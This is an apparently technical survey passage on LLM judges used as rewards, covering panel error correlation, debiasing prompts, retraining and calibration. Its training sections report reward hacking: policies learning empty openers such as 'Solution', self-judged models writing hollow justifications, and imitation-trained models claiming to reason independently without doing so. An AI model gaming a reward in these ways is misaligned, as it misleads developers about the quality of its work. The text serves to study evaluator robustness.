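The best-known case for panels rests partly on diluting individual judges' biases. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, the panel performed better, showed less bias towards outputs from its own members' families, and cost less than a seventh as much. These results do not show that the panel's members make independent errors.

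*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured that independence. Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so by the formula above, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

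The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right on about 94%, after allowing for some items being harder than others. On a second set of sentence pairs, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. But developers need labelled examples to find out which judge is best.

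Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would almost never all make the same mistake. More sophisticated vote weighting barely helped. The best stable method closed 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the estimate for independent judges.

Using models from different companies made the judges' errors only slightly less correlated. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering increased the correlation, perhaps because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes.

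Annotators often disagreed about these sentence pairs, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli found a similar effective number, 2.0, on RewardBench, where each pair of answers has a known winner. All nine judges there also retained some preference for the answer labelled A, so combining them would not have removed position bias. Combining judges also would not have removed the excess preference for length that Mikhailov and colleagues found in most of theirs.

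Adding many more judges has not solved the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same kinds of task and again found an effective number of about two. They also reordered the answer options for one judge at a time to see whether changing the prompt makes a judge more independent. The judge's labels changed, but in 86 of 91 comparisons its errors stayed more closely related to the other judges' errors than if the same number of labels had changed at random. Li and colleagues could not separate the effect of reordering from ordinary variation between calls. Their results and Kohli's come from fixed sets of short classification or preference questions, and correlations on long agent trajectories could be higher or lower.

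### When a policy searches for the panel's errors

A panel's average error on a fixed set of outputs can understate the danger in training, because optimisation favours the outputs that the panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed this for best-of-N, where the panel scores several candidates and keeps the one with the highest average. They divided each judge's error into a part shared by the whole panel and a part specific to that judge. If these parts are independent of each other and the specific parts have equal variance, then:

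variance of the average error = variance of the shared part + variance of the specific part / n

expected disagreement = (n − 1) / n × variance of the specific part

Disagreement here is the variance of the judges' scores for the same output. The part of the error that all judges share raises or lowers every score equally, so it doesn't change the disagreement. A penalty for disagreement therefore acts only on errors that differ between judges, which averaging already reduces.

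Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone are not enough to detect a shared error. If five judges all give a rollout a 9, it may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 4 and all five judges may have overrated it. The scores are the same either way, so developers need outside evidence, such as a known correct answer, or a further assumption about how the judges err.

The main guarantee limits how far the panel can overrate the candidate it selects from K candidates, and how much quality the selection can lose compared with the best candidate:

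expected overrating ≤ average offset for the prompt + √(2v × ln K)

expected loss of quality ≤ 2 × √(2v × ln K)

The offset is any amount by which the panel overrates every answer to that prompt. It cancels out of the second bound because it does not affect which candidate wins. The number v limits the spread of the average error, and for normally distributed errors it equals the variance calculated earlier. With s = 1, no offset and 32 candidates, the bound on overrating is 2.63 for one judge, 2.17 for the five judges with r = 0.6, and 1.18 for five independent judges.

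The single judge's bound reaches 2.63 at 32 candidates. The correlated panel's bound reaches that level at about 160 candidates, and the bound for five independent judges at about 34 million. These are upper bounds rather than predictions, but they suggest that a correlated panel only delays the point at which heavy optimisation finds its errors.

The guarantee assumes that the judges share a calibrated scale, that their errors average zero over the candidates being sampled, and that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. If the generator adapts to earlier scores, the conditions on the errors must still hold after each adaptation. Training a policy against the panel can break these conditions by moving the policy towards outputs that all the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab say that their bounds do not cover a policy that fully co-evolves with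 the scores. They also derived a bound that estimates v from data and does not assume normal tails. On a set of maths problems, this bound was too loose to be useful with 80 pairs of answers, and they estimate that a useful version would need about 100,000 pairs.

Their experiments with real models also used single answers. In one, a panel of four reward models from three families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. In another, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. The mean selected a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems, although about 37% had one among their 32 candidates. The minimum and the penalised mean each reached 10.8%, one more problem than the mean, and the best single judge reached 7.5%. This was a weak test of the rules because the small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the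 time, but it gives little reason to prefer a complicated rule to the mean.

### Panels as rewards in training

The early evidence from training concerns reward models rather than language models prompted to act as judges. Coste and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold standard and had it label pairs of answers. They trained panels of five smaller reward models on those labels, giving every member the same data but a different random seed. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

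With best-of-N, the gold-standard score did not decline under the minimum or the penalised mean, even with up to 12,500 samples per prompt. It eventually declined under the ordinary mean when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

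Disagreement within the panel helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the penalised mean. The policy trained on the mean apparently found answers that some members overrated and others did not, and the penalty lowered the reward for those answers.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five copies of a model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. They could then compare panels whose members were pretrained separately with panels whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In one best-of-N summarization test, the selected summaries beat the starting model's 90% of the time with separately pretrained members,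 87.3% with members that shared pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same data decided the wins, so it may have shared some of the panel's errors.

Even with separately pretrained panels, the policy learned bad habits during reinforcement learning. The share of a chat assistant's answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was factual consistency, however, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual mistakes less likely but the summaries less useful. All the panel members rewarded these changes, so a more cautious rule for combining their scores had little disagreement to penalise.

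The two studies probably differ because their reward models learned from data with different errors. Randomly flipped labels do not favour lists or length, so they do not give the panel's members a shared bias towards either. Human preference data can slightly favour longer summaries, and every member may learn that bias, which training may then amplify. Coste and colleagues also used a reward model as their gold standard, so a trick that raised both its score and the panel's without improving the output would have counted as an improvement.

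Prompted judges have since failed in a similar way. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K without using the correct answers in the reward. A judge read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". In the simplest version, the model being trained judged its own solutions. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to write empty justifications such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

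The researchers then added three frozen judges from other model families and averaged the four log-probabilities. The reward became less noisy, as expected from averaging, but it again kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. The policy had learned templates that most of the judges scored highly even when the solution was wrong.

Averaging log-probabilities sharply lowers the reward for a solution that even one judge firmly rejects, so this panel was not especially lenient. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is lower than if all four had given it 0.3. Using the minimum score might still have delayed the collapse, but Rentschler and Roberts did not report a run with it. One of the judges was the model being trained, so the panel was less independent than four separate judges would have been. In the self-judging set-up, giving the judge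 the correct answer on just 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse. That fits Afrin and Shihab's argument that detecting a shared error requires outside evidence.

All of these training results concern single answers. For multi-step agents, *Tool-R1* (2025) and *ParaAgent* (2026) each describe training with a single language-model judge of the final answer, so neither directly compares one judge with a panel. *ParaAgent* tested two candidate judges on 100 trajectories with human labels, and each agreed with people on 89% of verdicts about quality. Combining the two would help only if their 11 errors each fell on different trajectories, which the agreement rates don't show.

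### Choosing and paying for the members

A panel of the most accurate judges may be a poor choice if they all fail on the same items. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two. On all four datasets, they found a replacement that raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and a measure of its diversity by 25–56%. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and those they added ranked between 15th and 32nd. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones.

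Diversity alone is a bad target, since a judge that answers at random makes errors unrelated to the other judges' errors. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by accepting only panels that were also more accurate than the original. Choosing judges for a reward is harder because the outputs change during training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that agreement between their reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs fell as training went on, so measurements from before training may not show which errors the judges will share later.

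A panel multiplies the number of judge calls. Scoring a GRPO group of eight rollouts takes 40 calls with five pointwise judges, and 280 with five pairwise judges that compare every pair in both orders. Using small judges, as Verga and colleagues did, can offset some of the added expense. Adding more judges also eventually helps little. Five of Kohli's nine judges provided about 90% of the full panel's effective votes, and Coste and colleagues saw little improvement beyond four or five reward models.

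Reward models can share most of their computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave several small scoring layers one common language model and took the minimum of their scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to save computation, including using members that differ only in a small set of added weights, and averaging the weights of several reward models into one. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that members with the same pretraining made more similar errors, which suggests that building a panel from one underlying model sacrifices some of the independence that makes a panel useful.

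## Changing the judge's instructions or retraining it to ignore a cue

A panel keeps any bias that all its members share, so developers may have to correct the individual judges. They can rewrite the judge's prompt, which is quick and works with any model. They can also retrain the judge on examples in which a misleading cue, such as a fake citation, accompanies a wrong answer. The main experiments on both approaches used single answers, not agent trajectories.

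### Four changes to the prompt

The most direct change is to name a bias and warn the judge against it. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, wrote a warning for each of seven biases. Their standard prompt amounts to this:

> Decide which output answers the question correctly. Be objective and avoid bias.

For authority bias, the revised prompt adds a passage along these lines:

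> Some answers cite studies or famous institutions. Those references may be fake, and they don't make a claim true. An answer with no references may still be right. Judge only the facts.

The standard prompt already asks the judge to be objective, so the comparison measures what a specific warning adds to a general one.

Developers can also give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria to score before choosing a winner. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, each scored from 1 to 5. The judge gave its verdict separately, so it could score one answer higher and still choose the other. A rubric directs the judge's attention to the listed qualities, but the judge may still mistake length for completeness or neat formatting for clarity.

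Forced reasoning makes the judge write a step-by-step analysis before its verdict, in the hope that it will check the content instead of relying on a superficial feature.

In Yin and colleagues' version of self-review, the judge first gives a verdict as usual. It then receives that verdict with a definition of one bias, analyses whether the bias influenced the choice, and answers yes or no. Finally, it sees the verdict and the analysis and decides again, so the process takes three calls instead of one.

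Warnings to ignore a cue are easier to write for judging factual answers than for judging agents' work. A fake citation adds nothing to a claim that the judge can check for itself. But a log line recording that the tests passed may be evidence about an agent's work, and a judge told to ignore such lines could become less accurate.

### Nine strategies compared

Soumik tested nine strategies on five judges between April and June 2025, so newer models may respond differently. The main results cover a plain prompt, order swapping, the rubric, forced reasoning, and a combination in which the judge uses the rubric and reasons step by step in both orders. The other four were two kinds of panel, a prompt with a reference answer, and a larger combination.

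One test used 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, with human preferences as the labels. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with those labels.

| Judge | Plain | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
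| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

The combined strategy gained 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both gains remain statistically significant after correcting for 20 comparisons. Claude's gain from reasoning alone remains significant after that correction under one statistical test but not under another. The rubric alone never moved a judge by more than about two points. With the combined strategy, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat every other configuration in the table and cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison.

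Part of Gemini 2.5 Flash's improvement comes from an increase in ties. The human labels include 97 ties, but Gemini called only 17 with the plain prompt. The number rose to 65 with the combined strategy, which counts a disagreement between the two orders as a tie. This brings the judge closer to the human labels, but a tie gives a policy nothing to learn from. Claude's ties fell from 98 to 50, so extra ties don't explain its improvement. The new prompt seems to have produced better decisions.

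The second test used 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal. The same strategies gave a very different picture:

| Judge | Plain | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
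| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

Swapping lowered accuracy for every judge, and the combined strategy lowered Llama's by 13 points. Some of this loss comes from the scoring. LLMBar has no ties, so a swapped judge gets credit only if it is right in both orders, and its accuracy can't exceed that of either call alone. The loss would be smaller in a reward that counts a tie as half a win.

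Scoring can't explain everything, though, because the rubric uses only one call and still lowered Llama's accuracy by eight points. Forced reasoning was the safest choice, since it never reduced agreement on MT-Bench or accuracy on LLMBar, but several of the gains are too small to distinguish from chance.

### Better agreement with people, but not less bias

Soumik's third test measured the biases directly with 375 controlled pairs. Some pairs contained identical answers, some gave the same content in markdown (headings, lists and bold type) and in plain prose, and some matched a short answer with a version padded to nearly three times its length. The bias scores are signed preferences, where 1 means the judge always chose the first answer, the markdown version or the longer answer.

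Position bias was at most 0.04 in size for all five judges. The preference for markdown was much larger, and the preference for length varied in direction:

| Judge | Markdown, plain prompt | Length, plain prompt | Length, reasoning | Length, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
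| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions of 30 answers to check whether people share the preference for markdown. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it for 73–97% of the same pairs and GPT-4o chose it for 53%. Two people are too few to establish what readers want, but the gap between them and the two Gemini judges is large.

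The combined strategy did little to reduce these preferences, even where it improved agreement the most. Claude's markdown score rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its slight preference for short answers became a slight preference for long ones. Four of the five judges moved towards longer answers. Each length score is based on only 50 pairs, so the smaller changes may be chance, but GPT-4o's score rose by 0.32.

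The combined prompt improved Claude's agreement with people so much that a developer checking only that measure would miss the judge's biases. Used as a source of reward, the judge might still train a policy to add headings, and would now also favour padding. Forced reasoning did somewhat better on formatting, reducing the markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both still strongly preferred markdown.

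### Warnings and self-review, bias by bias

Yin and colleagues tested newer judges (Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B) for seven biases. For three of the biases, they had a model rewrite wrong answers to add fake citations, confident phrasing or professional formatting, and rewrite correct answers to be plainer or more hesitant. For the other four, they used existing test sets. Each set had 500 examples.

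The following table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three judges. For position, it gives the share of verdicts that survived a swap.

| Bias | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 67.0 | 82.7 | 77.5 |
| Position | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.9 |
| Emotional tone | 83.8 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| Length | 88.5 | 88.3 | 95.3 |
| Bandwagon | 91.3 | 93.9 | 95.5 |
| Confidence | 94.7 | 97.1 | 97.3 |
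| Formatting | 94.7 | 94.1 | 97.1 |

Warnings helped most against fake authority. Gemma's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 74.8%, and Claude's from 78.8% to 90.6%. But warnings lowered the result in 7 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, including formatting for all three judges and length for two of them. The largest loss was 1.8 points, for Claude on position. A change that small may be noise, because Claude's consistency under self-review ranged from 91.2% to 92.6% across three sets of results in the paper.

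Self-review improved 20 of the 21 combinations. The exception was position for gpt-oss-120b, where consistency fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. Self-review was particularly useful for length, where the warning had no effect on average. With self-review, Gemma's accuracy on length rose from 76.4% to 91.6%.

Self-review corrected 28 of Claude's 106 initial errors with fake authority, while the warning corrected 62. Self-review did less because it has the judge examine why it made its choice. In one example, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed, and the judge chose an answer saying that the paper documented a link with vaccination. During its review, the judge recognised that the paper was fraudulent. But it also decided that it might have picked the answer for its relevance to the question, so it reported no bias and kept the wrong verdict.

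### Ignoring a cue or turning against it

In Yin and colleagues' tests of authority, confidence and formatting, the cue always accompanies the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100% on the authority test. The results therefore cannot show whether a warned judge has learned to ignore citations or to distrust them. If it distrusts them, a policy may learn to leave out genuine sources, which would be bias substitution.

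Retraining can create the same problem. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tested judges on JudgeBiasBench, a set of 4,504 pairs covering twelve biases, and then trained new judges to resist those biases. For most of the biases, GPT-4o wrote plausible wrong answers that contained a subtle error and prominently displayed the cue, such as an especially assertive tone. GPT-4o then checked that the original good answer was still better, which removed 11.9% of the examples. The developers instead changed the prompt for bandwagon claims and the order of the answers for position bias.

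The developers first had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples per bias. They then trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for choosing the better answer and a penalty of 0.5 for a badly formatted verdict. Before training, adding a cue overturned 26.9% of the verdicts the judge had got right. Training with added cues reduced that to 10.8%, while the same training without them reduced it to 20.7%.

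That improvement came with some loss of general accuracy. The new judge did slightly worse than the version trained without the added cues on all four general benchmarks, and the largest drop was 3.7 points on JudgeBench.

The developers also trained reward models. They compared one good answer with several wrong ones at once, and raised the share that the good answer receives in this formula:

share of an answer = exp(its score / 0.5) / sum of exp(score / 0.5) over all the answers

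Suppose the good answer scores 2, an ordinary wrong answer scores 1 and a wrong answer with a cue scores 1.5. Their shares are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Training pushes each wrong answer's score down in proportion to its share, so it pushes the one with the cue about 2.7 times as hard as the ordinary one. For a reward model built on Llama 3.1, this method cut the rate of overturned verdicts to 9.3%, compared with 31.2% for a standard method without the added cues.

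The results suggest that these judges learned to treat the cues as signs of a wrong answer, as they were in the training data, instead of ignoring them. A judge that ignored a cue would be about as accurate with it as without it. The trained Qwen judge's accuracy rose from 72.1% on the original pairs to 77.4% on the same pairs after the developers added cues, and the Llama reward model's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 83.7%. Alternatively, rewriting the answers may have made some pairs easier, but the untrained Qwen model's accuracy fell by about ten points on the same rewritten pairs.

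### Making the cue useless

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains models to ignore a cue with a method called epistemic independence training. The researchers added claims such as "90% of people choose B" to two-option exam questions. Half of the claims pointed to the right answer and half to the wrong one, so a model could not become more accurate by following the crowd or by opposing it. Similarly, if a judge is trained on pairs in random order, it cannot become more accurate by favoring one position.

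They then trained small Qwen3 models with a version of GRPO. Leaving aside a bonus of 0.1 for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| | Crowd is right | Crowd is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 1 | 1.5 |
| Model is wrong | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Under these rewards, the model should side with the crowd only when it is more than about 61% sure that the crowd's option is correct. If it is 55% sure, choosing that option earns 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.33 on average, while choosing the other option earns 0.45 × 1.5 − 0.55 × 0.3, or about 0.51. Wang and colleagues are therefore not quite right that the best policy ignores the crowd entirely.

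This tilt may matter to the result, since making the cue uninformative was apparently not enough by itself. When the researchers removed the bonuses and penalties related to the crowd, the share of answers that withstood a false claim fell from 80.0% to 65.8%, close to the 63.6% before training.

The full method worked fairly well. On 432 questions from subjects outside the training set, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 84.4% with no claim, from 70.1% to 83.3% with a false claim, and from 83.8% to 91.9% with a true one. The crowd still had some influence, since the accuracy gap between true and false claims shrank only from 13.7 points to 8.6.

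Without the balance, a model trained only on false claims learned to move away from whatever the crowd supported. It kept its answer after a false claim 84.2% of the time, slightly more often than with the full method. But when the claim was true, the share of unchanged answers fell from 90.4% to 71.2%.

Wang and colleagues also tested warnings and training by imitation. Warnings made the smallest model more accurate when the crowd was wrong (from 68.3% to 75.4%) but made the 4-billion-parameter model less accurate (from 70.1% to 64.9%). After imitation training, models often wrote that they should think independently without doing so. Of 50 sampled responses, 89% contained such language and only 12% used relevant subject knowledge. A judge's statement that it has disregarded a cue is therefore poor evidence that it has.

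All these models were answering exam questions, and the researchers leave applying the method to judges for future work. Developers would need right and wrong answers that contain each cue equally often. That is easy for a fake citation but harder for length, because longer answers often contain more information.

### Empty answers that earned full reward

The clearest training failure among these studies occurred even though the judge could see the correct answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on reasoning questions, using Qwen2.5-72B to compare each response with a reference answer and return yes or no. During one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (short pieces of text). The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge often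 accepted as correct.

If a policy can solve a problem 30% of the time and the judge accepts an empty opener 70% of the time, the opener earns more than twice the reward on average, so training favours the opener. Once every rollout in a GRPO group is an accepted opener, nothing pushes the policy back towards solving the problem.

The researchers then gave ten empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table shows how often the judges accepted them. The last column gives the rate for the most successful response on any one set, which matters more for training because a policy needs to find only one response that works.

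| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary judge training | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, also trained on empty openers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

To build the last judge, Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained the judge to reproduce the labels. The last three rows show that training on ordinary examples alone accounts for most of the drop in the average. Adding the first sentences mainly fixed the remaining failures, such as a blank response that the judge trained only on ordinary examples accepted 11.5% of the time on one set. The two trained judges agreed with people about equally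 well.

Asking judges to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts was unreliable against these responses. On the maths questions in GSM8K, it raised the share of empty responses that Qwen2.5-7B accepted from 12.8% to 87.6%. On a set of questions from many subjects, it lowered the share for Qwen2.5-72B from 51.4% to 5.3%. The test doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of voting, but the results suggest that the gains from reasoning on LLMBar may not carry over.

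Removing the question from the prompt, which left the judge with only the response and the reference answer, worked better on maths. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps the judge had been solving the problem itself and crediting the response with its own solution. The change helped much less on a set of open-ended questions, where the rate fell from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge often needs the question to assess whether such an answer is correct.

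### Biases that nobody named or trained on

A developer cannot warn a judge about a bias that nobody has noticed. Yin and colleagues therefore tried a self-review that asked Claude Opus 4.6 about "any systematic bias" without naming one. Averaged over the seven biases, Claude's score rose from 91.2% to 93.0%, compared with 94.4% when the review named the right bias. The general review thus achieved more than half of the specific review's average gain, but for length it added only 0.8 points, compared with 4.6 for the specific one. Listing all seven biases without saying which applied gave an average of 93.3%.

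The same study tested a separate model trained to detect four biases and report them to the judge. For the three biases outside its training, its advice lowered accuracy in five of nine cases. The advice also made all three judges less consistent when the order of the answers changed, even though the model had been trained to detect position bias. For Gemma, consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

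Wang and colleagues trained the model only on claims about majority opinion, then tested it on other cues. When a claim of expert authority supported the wrong answer, training raised accuracy from 73.1% to 75.6%. The gain was larger on other benchmarks, including HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, where accuracy rose from 26.5% to only 43.0%.

The largest reported transfer was to irrelevant personal details, where accuracy rose from 45.9% to 85.0%. This figure needs checking because the untrained model's four results for such details are almost identical on the validation and test questions. That is unlikely for two different sets of questions and may be a copying error. On HellaSwag and a medical exam benchmark, the same kind of cue did little harm before training, and accuracy rose by only 4.0 and 1.5 points.

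Training the judge to discount other people's opinions did not reduce its bias toward the first option. When the correct answer came second, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9% after training, while it stayed above 90% when the correct answer came first. There is no particular reason to expect this training to also teach a model to ignore the order of the options.

The judge trained on empty openers generalised better, but over a narrower range, since all ten test responses had no content. It rejected nearly all of them, including single symbols and the word for "solution" in other languages, although none had appeared in its training data. Zhao and colleagues note that empty phrases, such as a claim to have checked the work, could also appear at the end of a response, and they leave those for later research. Such a phrase might be more dangerous in an agent's trajectory, where it would follow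 many steps of real activity.

The run that collapsed used the original Qwen2.5-72B judge. The main tests of the retrained judges use fixed responses, and so do the tests of better prompts by Soumik and by Yin and colleagues. A new policy trained against the retrained judge would no longer gain much from writing "Solution", but it could learn to produce other responses that the judge wrongly accepts, including ones no developer thought to put in the judge's training data.

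## Calibrating the judge against human labels

Developers calibrate a judge by having people label a sample of outputs, then using the gaps between those labels and the judge's scores to correct its scores on the remaining outputs. Human labels can expose errors that developers didn't think to cover when retraining the judge, because people can mark a verdict wrong without first naming the bias behind it.

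Developers may calibrate a judge to get an accurate average, such as the share of tasks an agent completes. They may also want each score to be a probability, so that 80% of the trajectories scored 0.8 succeed, or they may want to rank rollouts of the same task correctly. GRPO trains on differences between such rollouts, so it depends on the ranking, but the best-developed calibration methods correct the average.

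### Correcting an average

Sensitivity is the share of real successes that a judge passes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it fails. Together they determine the pass rate that developers observe:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this for the true rate, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

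true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80 passes 60% of an agent's trajectories. The true success rate is 0.40 / 0.70, or about 0.57. Out of 100 trajectories, the judge passes about 51 of the 57 successes and about 9 of the 43 failures.

This judge overstates the agent's true rate when it is below 67% and understates it when it is above 67%. If training raised the true rate from 20% to 90%, the observed rate would rise from 34% to 83%, so the observed improvement would be almost a third smaller than the true one.

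Prediction-powered inference doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average over many trajectories and adds the average gap between people and the judge on a few:

estimate = judge's mean on all trajectories + mean of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled ones

Suppose the judge passes 60% of 10,000 trajectories. People label a random 200 of them and pass 112, while the judge passes 118 of the same 200. The judge's pass rate on this sample is 3 percentage points higher than the human pass rate, so the estimated human pass rate for all 10,000 is 57%.

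Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also tests a refinement called PPI++, which controls how much the estimate relies on the judge:

estimate = human mean on the labelled trajectories + λ × (judge's mean on all − judge's mean on the labelled ones)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. For the judge in the example, the estimate is most precise when λ is about 0.71. The table shows each method's standard error with 200 randomly chosen labelled trajectories and enough unlabelled ones to make the judge's average practically exact.

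| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.7 points |
| PPI++ with λ = 0.71 | 2.5 points |

For this judge, the sensitivity and specificity correction is no more precise than ignoring the judge and averaging the labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has lower variance than that correction. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applied several versions of it to R-Judge, a set of agent interactions labelled for safety, where the judge's average was off by about 13 points. The corrected intervals were still reliable and were 16–20% narrower than intervals based on the human labels alone.

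The older correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, works better when the agent changes. Suppose the true success rate rises to 90% and developers have only the old labels. The judge now passes 83% of trajectories, and the older correction gives 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.90, which matches the true rate. Prediction-powered inference gives 0.80 because it subtracts the average gap between the judge's scores and the old human labels, and that gap depends on the mix of successes and failures. Lee and colleagues chose the older correction for this reason, but it works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same as the agent changes.

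### What a recalibrated score does to the policy

Developers could apply the same correction to each verdict before using it as a reward. With the example's error rates, a pass becomes (1 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or 1.14, and a fail becomes −0.29. These rewards are correct on average, since a successful trajectory, which passes 90% of the time, earns an average of 1 and a failed one earns an average of 0. However, the correction is a positive linear rescaling, which GRPO's normalisation removes, so the advantages are the same as with the raw verdicts.

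GRPO doesn't need this correction if the errors are random. When half the rollouts in a large group succeed, a perfect judge gives successes an advantage of 1 and failures −1. The judge in the example gives them average advantages of 0.70 and −0.70. Its mistakes don't change the direction of the signal, but they weaken it, so learning takes more rollouts.

A monotone recalibration can stretch some parts of the scale more than others, as long as a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected one. Isotonic regression, the usual method, fits a rising step function to the human labels. Monotone recalibration doesn't change which rollout best-of-N picks, apart from ties, but it can change what a policy learns under GRPO. Suppose three rollouts score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and recalibration changes these to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The ranking is the same, but the middle rollout's advantage goes from 0.39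 to −0.46, so training now discourages it.

That change may be an improvement, since raw scores can be badly overconfident. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) compared a judge's token probabilities with the probabilities it stated when asked, using 490 pairs of answers. Where the token probabilities favoured answer A most strongly, they averaged 0.98, but A was better only 61% of the time. The stated probabilities were less overconfident. In their highest range, they averaged 0.88, and A was better 76% of the time.

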